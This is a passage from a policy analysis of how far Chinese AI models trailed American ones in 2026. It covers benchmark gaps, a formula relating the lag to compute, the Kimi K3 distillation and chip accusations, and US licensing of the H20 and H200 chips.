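CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to software engineering, cybersecurity, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then converts θ to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

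The distance between the models varied enormously from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
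| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three benchmarks in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include. The puzzles and PortBench are not public, so developers cannot easily train for them. That is a likely reason for the difference, but V4 Pro may also be better at short problems than at long tasks. PortBench is both private and long, so its result fits either explanation.

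CAISI and the bureau that runs the export controls both belong to the Commerce Department, and outsiders cannot check a private benchmark. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. CAISI's eight-month estimate is also close to the time OpenAI took to gain the 8 points by which Epoch found open-weight models trailing. For tasks a model was not trained on, CAISI's figure is probably a better guide than DeepSeek's.

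### Gaps in per cent

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The best American model led by 2.7 per cent in user ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

A percentage is a poor way to describe a lead in Arena's ratings because, as with chess ratings, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the top rating is about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing those votes. Votes also depend on what people ask. If most people ask questions that both models answer well, a large difference on hard tasks will hardly affect the ratings.

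Percentage gaps in benchmark scores have a related problem. No score can go above 100, so the gap shrinks as both sides approach the maximum. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, that the performance gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In October the Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. The gap also varies by test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 42 per cent behind on abstract puzzles. The falling percentages are evidence that Chinese models improved, but they do not measure how much American models improved over the same period.

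### Estimates since July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led many people to revise their estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones. Until then, American policymakers had relied on estimates of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that the gap had narrowed, writing that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

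Others were less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the model very good but put it at least four months behind, and guessed six. British and American government testers found it well below the frontier in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Some of the shorter estimates measure the time between a model's release and the release of a follower that matched it. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the level of GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, so GPT-5.4 was no longer the best model. The calculation is correct, and yaroslavvb points out this limitation, but it measures the gap at the moment most favorable to the Chinese company.

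SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and finds that this time halves with each new era. The measure reflects how fast a new kind of capability spreads once someone has shown that it is possible. The lag at the frontier could still be steady, because the leaders may also start the next era sooner.

Researchers measure the lag in cybersecurity separately because governments want to know how long defenders have before dangerous skills become freely available. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this lag. It found that open-weight models trailed frontier models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight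 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The two analyses used different tests, so the later figure doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew. It may have grown, however, because in April AISI saw two American models make some of the largest jumps it had recorded, and the lag increases each month until open-weight models match such a jump.

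Also in October, Jake Sullivan said at Harvard, where he now teaches, that the American lead was "somewhere in the order of six months or so" and credited it largely to chips (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). He helped design the controls and so has a reputation to defend, but he could easily have claimed a larger lead.

The newest figures are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it reached the level of an American model within 93 days by one index, and trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. In April, Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the gap at only 6 points. Artificial Analysis seems to have made its index harder since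 then, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 46 while the older Kimi K2.6 had scored 54, so the two gaps are not comparable. Still, a Chinese model that is three months behind by one measure can clearly be far behind by another.

American models have meanwhile improved quickly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November. The best score in April had been about 159. Some of that rise could come from a change of method that Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Scores also shift as Epoch adds results. DeepSeek's V3.2 gained almost two points between two of Epoch's tables without any change to the model.

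Together, these estimates support a lag of six to eight months for most of 2026. Most estimates of three months or less are measured from a release date or use tests on which Chinese models do especially well. The lag was longer in early 2024, but it has not clearly widened or closed since then. It may soon grow, since The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Zhipu's next large model was late and that Moonshot feared delays.

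### A simple model of the lag

Extending the formula lag = log R / log g to a follower that also learns new methods late helps to explain lags of this size. The extension is this reference's own illustration, and no one has fitted it to data.

Suppose that the leader's physical compute grows by a factor h each year and its algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. Its effective compute then grows by g = h × a. The follower has 1/r as much physical compute and learns each method d years after the leader. Its effective compute is therefore smaller than the leader's by a factor of

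r × a^d

where r comes from having fewer chips and a^d from using older methods. Going back one year divides the leader's effective compute by g. The lag is the number of years we have to go back before the leader had only as much as the follower has now, so g^lag = r × a^d. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = (ln r + d ln a) / ln g

Suppose computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow fourfold a year (h = a = 4), so that together they grow by a factor of g = 16. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and no delay in methods then lags by ln 10 / ln 16 = 0.83 years, or 10 months. If the follower also learns new methods half a year late, the lag grows by 3 months. With a fifth of the leader's chips and no delay, the lag is 7 months.

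The growth rates are uncertain. In 2025, Egan estimated that training compute was growing 4.5 times a year, and Lin and Heim estimated that algorithms were improving 2.8 times a year. More recently, Bogaart and colleagues reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure includes AI chips for all uses, and compute for the largest training runs can grow faster for a while if companies devote a larger share of their chips to training.

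| Growth per year | r = 5, no delay | r = 10, no delay | r = 10, half a year's delay | Effect of doubling r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4, a = 4 | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months | +3 months |
| h = 4.5, a = 2.8 | 8 months | 11 months | 13 months | +3 months |
| h = 2.5, a = 2.8 | 10 months | 14 months | 17 months | +4 months |

The lag grows only if the ratio of American to Chinese compute keeps growing. Suppose that American compute grows fourfold each year and export controls hold Chinese growth to threefold. With a at 4, the lag increases by only about five weeks a year. Starting from 10 months, it would take about 11 years to reach Amodei's target of two years. A sudden tightening works faster, but halving China's supply produces a one-time increase of only about three months.

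Faster progress shortens the lag in months even if the follower gains no ground. If g rose from 16 to 256, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be 5 months behind instead of 10, but the leader would still have ten times the effective compute. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier models "but the months are denser now". Faster progress has probably shortened the lag in this way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. At that pace, progress that used to take 14 months takes a little over 7, so faster progress at the frontier could explain the entire fall in the lag since early 2024.

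Whether the lead is better measured in months or in capability depends on how it will be used. Six months is little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, however fast AI is improving. In a contest between the two sides' models, the gap in capability matters more, and it can stay the same or grow even as the lead in months shrinks.

The predictions are roughly consistent with what researchers have measured. Epoch's count of where AI chips have gone since 2022 puts 72 per cent of compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which gives an r of about 7 and a lag of 8 to 12 months. Sullivan thought that smuggled and rented chips bring China's compute closer to 40 per cent of America's, which would make r about 2.5 and the lag 4 to 6 months. But this agreement is weak evidence, because there is so much freedom to choose r, d and the growth rates.

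### Whether efficiency favours the follower

Gains from better methods don't change the ratio in the formula when both sides share them, although critics of the controls often argue that better methods will make the chip shortage matter less.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had reached much the same conclusion in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which introduced the access and performance effects that Heim and Huang later applied to DeepSeek. Pilz et al. expect large investors in compute to keep discovering new capabilities first even as older ones spread, and therefore advise governments to prepare for a time when dangerous capabilities are widely available.

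The argument assumes that both sides know the same methods. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish a great deal, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their work secret, so Chinese companies probably wait longer to learn the other side's methods. A Chinese company could reverse this by keeping a discovery to itself. If a follower with a tenth of the chips were half a year ahead in methods, it would still lag by 7 months, down from 10.

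The argument also assumes that a method is worth as much to a small developer as to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to the published literature, innovations they had not tested added a further gain of less than tenfold.

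They then trained models of various sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. After accounting for this, they could explain a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a similar division in small language models. Methods that help at any size made training up to 3.5 times as efficient, while methods designed for large scale made the smallest models worse.

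If many gains appear only at large scale, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from having more chips. In the extreme case, where methods help only through scale, the lag becomes ln r / ln h. A tenfold shortage would then cause a lag of 20 months instead of the 10 months given by the simple formula, making chip controls about twice as effective.

But the leading Chinese companies already train models far larger than those in either set of experiments, and the transformer has been public since 2017, so they already have most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The finding is a bigger problem for a university laboratory than for a company like Moonshot. It would become important for China if the next big advance worked only on clusters larger than any Chinese company can build.

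*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, makes the best case for the followers. It argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will end up with models almost as good as the best, even if the richest companies increase their compute much faster. The argument starts from training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as compute rises, toward a floor that no model can go below, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before.

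A lead can last indefinitely in months while mattering less and less. Suppose that loss above the irreducible floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, which is fairly typical of published scaling laws. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute then has 41 per cent more loss above the floor. If both sides' effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold in two and a half years. The follower is then still the same number of months behind and still has 41 per cent more loss above the floor. But both amounts have fallen to about a third of what they were, so the difference between them has shrunk by almost two-thirds.

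Whether it matters less depends on how loss relates to useful work. Small differences in reliability can add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 98 per cent of the time does so in 13 per cent. The argument also assumes that developers keep training models to predict the same kind of text. Since o1 they have put much of their effort into reasoning and long tasks, where a different law may apply. So far the models show little sign of converging on the hardest tests, and V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on three of CAISI's benchmarks. On easier tasks, such as the questions people ask on Arena, the models have indeed become hard to tell apart.

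Chip controls could also slow the discovery of new methods, if discoveries need a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

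Eight H100s fit in a single server, and every serious Chinese developer has thousands of chips. Barnett's result therefore suggests that controls will not stop Chinese engineers from innovating, though they could slow them somewhat. Compute-intensive innovations needed about twice as much compute each year, and published papers tend to omit failed ideas, which also used chips. His list covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out reasoning methods, which require a model to generate millions of answers. A shortage of chips probably prevents Chinese developers from making some discoveries, but this is a smaller handicap than having less compute to apply the discoveries they do make.

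Epoch's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on the formula. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which it labels speculative, are 16 and 120 times as high. With g at 16, the formula gives lags of 12 and 21 months. But by Epoch's rule, Kimi K2 Thinking was a little under 7 months behind the American frontier.

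So Moonshot did much better than expected from its training compute. One reason is that not all the American companies used their compute well. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored lower. Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of Chinese models, as CAISI's results suggest. Moonshot may also have benefited from American compute without having the chips, because distillation lets a developer gain some of the results of a stronger model's training by using that model's answers to train its own.

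## Kimi K3 and the copying of American models

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On many tests it came close to the best American models, which were only weeks old, and from 27 July anyone could download it. Within a week of the 16 July release, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The accusation matters for the export controls because a model built with smuggled chips and copied answers is poor evidence that a developer can do without American chips and models.

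### What Moonshot reported and what outsiders found

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's accompanying description, *Kimi K3*. No developer had released a larger open-weight model.

Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). Opus 4.8, the oldest of the three, had been out for 49 days. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks test either vision or work as an agent, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. None test hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on hard mathematics, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot admitted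 "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Other outside results were just as uneven. K3 ranked first on Arena for building web pages and fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI had it try to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript into a working attack. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the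 American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get these results from them.

### Why K3 revived the argument over chips

When R1 appeared, supporters of the controls could argue that the controls had hardly begun to work, but K3 came out almost three years after the rule that ended legal sales of the H800. In the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had just announced a large model of its own.

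Moonshot also did not sell K3 cheaply, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek had priced R1 at about 4 per cent of what OpenAI charged. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) identifies pricing as the sharpest difference between the two releases. Moonshot evidently thought customers would pay for K3's quality.

Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". He thought K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright. He attributed Moonshot's progress mainly to its own engineering, and quoted its claim that K3's design and training turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of K2, its July 2025 model.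 But he suspected that Chinese companies save money by catching up while American ones pay to look for the next big advance. If so, part of their efficiency would disappear once they had nobody to follow.

Moonshot soon had to stop accepting new subscribers, which supporters of the controls could cite as a sign that it had enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve it widely. This is weak evidence, though, because sudden success can leave any company short of chips.

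### Which chips trained K3

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

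The word "likely" leaves open whether these chips trained K3, and some arithmetic suggests that Moonshot could have managed without them. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. If it used 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the main training run took

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

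A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of that speed, about 2,750 of them, or 38 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would have finished the run in 90 days. About 7,000 H800s, bought while they were still legal, would have done the same work. Experiments and later stages of training would increase the total, perhaps several times over. Even so, a few thousand chips can produce a model of this kind, so a small leak in the controls is enough to supply one developer.

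Nvidia's description of K3 offers weak evidence that Moonshot used newer hardware. It says Moonshot prepared the model during fine-tuning for the MXFP4 and MXFP8 number formats, which Blackwell chips handle directly but older Nvidia chips do not. However, engineers can emulate these formats on older chips, and Moonshot may have chosen the formats to suit customers who own Blackwells.

Lambert gives mixed evidence about Moonshot's access to chips. When he visited the company and joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s, its researchers were shocked. But he has heard that Chinese developers get meaningful amounts of training compute by getting around the export controls. Until recently they had fewer users than their American rivals, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training.

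### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to fix bugs in large programs. It collects thousands of programs with bugs and has a stronger model, the teacher, fix each one. It runs the repaired programs and keeps the fixes that work. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's successful answers token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it trains the student on new problems by trial and error, as was done with R1.

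The copied answers help most at the start of this practice. Under R1's scoring method, a model that fails all 16 attempts at a problem learns nothing from them, because no answer scores better than the rest. A student trained on the teacher's answers succeeds some of the time, so it can learn from the attempts that worked.

The teacher's developer paid for all the experiments it took to discover how to make a model that could do the task, including the ones that failed, while the student's developer pays to query the teacher and run a short training run. At a hypothetical price of $50 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

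This weakens a lead built on compute because the follower gets some of the benefit of chips that it does not own. If copying is worth a factor *k* in effective compute, the formula for the lag becomes

lag in years = (ln r + d ln a − ln k) / ln g

When effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, it doubles every three months, so copying that was worth one doubling would shorten the lag by three months. Copying may also reduce *d*, the delay before a follower learns a new method, because the copied model's answers can reveal how it approaches a problem.

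The student's developer still needs a strong model to start from and chips to train and serve it. It also has to wait for access to the teacher. If a company keeps its best model private for six months, others can't copy it during that time, but the company gives up six months of sales.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

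Freifeld's article for Reuters describes a still larger case. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators concentrated on software engineering and reasoning by agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

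Kratsios's post in July went beyond Anthropic's earlier claims by naming Fable 5 as the source of K3's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he called legitimate distillation vital and condemned only the covert, large-scale kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

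On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) similarly complained of a lack of evidence.

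The ministry's point about timing is a good one for Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June under a government order and restored it on 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3 came out. Moonshot might have added some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but it would have had little time for the practice that normally follows. The argument does not rule out the copying from older Claude models that Anthropic had described in February.

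### How much copying adds

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one by trial and error alone and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The first solved 47 per cent of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6 per cent. So distillation can transfer a great deal when the teacher is much stronger, its full reasoning is available and the student is small. K3 is a huge model, and American companies hide much of their models' reasoning, so Moonshot could probably gain less from distillation.

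Lambert doubts that Moonshot gained much from distillation. In *How distillation is used today*, he writes that fine-tuning sets have contained about a million prompts with good answers. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could fill such a set, unlike DeepSeek's 150,000. But one agent task may need dozens of exchanges, and at 30 per task, Moonshot would have collected only about 113,000 complete examples.

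Lambert thinks copying helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics, and that the model still needs a long process of practice and filtering afterwards. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy. As developers spend more on trial and error, copied answers contribute a smaller share of the final result. Lambert favours open models and has no access to Moonshot's training data, but his account of what copying can and cannot do is more specific than the White House's.

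The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weakness at hacking as support for the accusation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. This explanation is plausible, but K3 was also weak at hard mathematics, which Anthropic does not block. Moonshot may have just focused on programming and agents.

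Scaling01 looked for signs of copying in the speed of progress. Chinese models have risen faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Copying could cause that, but so could training for public tests or knowing from others' success what will work.

### Controls on access to American models

Existing export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), so American developers have relied mostly on their own defences. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and asks some customers to prove their identity. Anthropic wants companies and the government to share information about copying campaigns.

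For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government directly controlled access to two models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or a stronger related model, Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. The department applied that idea to people typing questions into models whose parameters stayed on Anthropic's servers.

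Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile.

Officials worried more about misuse than copying. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China would get the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, also mention a possible way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. But the order also happened to keep would-be copiers away from Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks.

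Critics thought the order would help China. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China" because it vindicated the country's drive for its own technology. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and governments in allied countries had lost the models without warning. An open-weight model protects against this, since nobody can switch off a copy that a customer already has. There is little evidence of how many customers changed suppliers. An interruption of nearly three weeks may have persuaded few of them to switch, though a longer one would give them a much better reason to.

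The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that export controls need a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number but cannot trace a model's answers that way. Still, a model that runs only on its maker's servers is easier to control than one that anyone can download. The June order failed mainly because it was too broad for Anthropic to carry out selectively.

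### Open weights

Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's parameters take up 1.56 terabytes. A user needs about 20 H100s just to hold them in memory. Few people can therefore run K3 at home, but any cloud company with ordinary AI servers can offer it to customers.

Releasing open weights is a considerable advantage for a developer short of chips. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers, but American cloud companies can serve K3 on Nvidia chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy. This weakens one of the better arguments for the controls, that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese companies from serving customers worldwide even if they could train good models. In exchange, Moonshot gives up some revenue. Other developers can also study K3 and train their own models on its answers, so improvements spread both to and from K3.

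The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models this way. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. This is only an association, since other news could have drawn programmers to Chinese projects in the same weeks. Lambert, however, says Chinese companies originally chose open models because they needed attention and users abroad, and open models brought them both.

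### Methods, copying and chips compared

Scaling01 estimates from early results on Epoch's index that K3 is about five months behind the American frontier. Effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, so five months corresponds to a factor of about 3.2 in effective compute. Epoch's chip count gives the United States about seven times as much compute as China. If the two countries' best developers have chips in roughly the same proportion, something other than chip supply made up the remaining factor of about 2.2.

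Smuggled and rented chips could account for the whole factor. Sullivan estimates that the ratio of compute is only 2.5 when they are included. Copying could also account for the whole factor if it was worth slightly more than a doubling of compute. A decision to use more of the available chips for training could do the same. The factor may also be smaller than it looks, because K3 does best on the kinds of tests that Moonshot chose to report.

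The contribution of Moonshot's own methods is harder to assess. The company reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over one year, a little below the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Lin and Heim estimated for the whole field. By that measure, its engineers kept up with progress elsewhere but did not clearly exceed it. Keeping up still mattered a lot, because learning new methods late would have lengthened Moonshot's lag.

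Skilled engineers with a few thousand good chips probably account for most of Kimi K3's capability, and copying answers from American models probably saved them weeks or months, mainly on programming and agent tasks. It is much less certain whether those chips were illegal. Moonshot has not disclosed its training data or hardware, and the public case against it rests largely on statements by American officials and a competitor. Moonshot's fears of delay in November 2026 do not show whether chips or copying mattered more, because it faced tighter limits on both at the same time.

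## The licences for H20 and H200 chips

In July 2026, when the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips, about ten other Chinese companies already held American licences to buy Nvidia's H200. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100, and until January 2026 BIS would almost certainly have refused to license it for China. Hardly any of the chips had arrived, though, because sales now also needed approval from the Chinese government, which was slow to give it.

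### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside the October 2023 export limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. For chips with its performance density, the requirement to notify BIS began at a TPP of 2,400.

Those limits covered calculating speed but not memory bandwidth. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s from its memory, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100, so it can match or beat the H100 at inference. This seemed a small concession in 2023 but a larger one after R1, whose training relied heavily on inference.

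In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for the chips it had in stock and on order, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. In July the administration reversed its position and promised licences. The next month Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

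Beijing had an obvious reason to prevent that. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Game Industry Library reports that by autumn Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s. The US government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

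### The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision

Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The act was weaker than a ban because it would have restricted exports only while chips were scarce in the United States.

The Senate added the act to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many of Nvidia's chips and would have gained priority for them, supported it. Nvidia opposed it, saying that American customers already came first. In early December negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final bill.

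Within days, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the decision to his October summit with President Xi in South Korea, where Trump said the two discussed chip purchases. The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which is the same speed as the H100, and has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100.

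### What the rule of January 2026 permits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can still refuse one. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

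| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Below both |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Below both |
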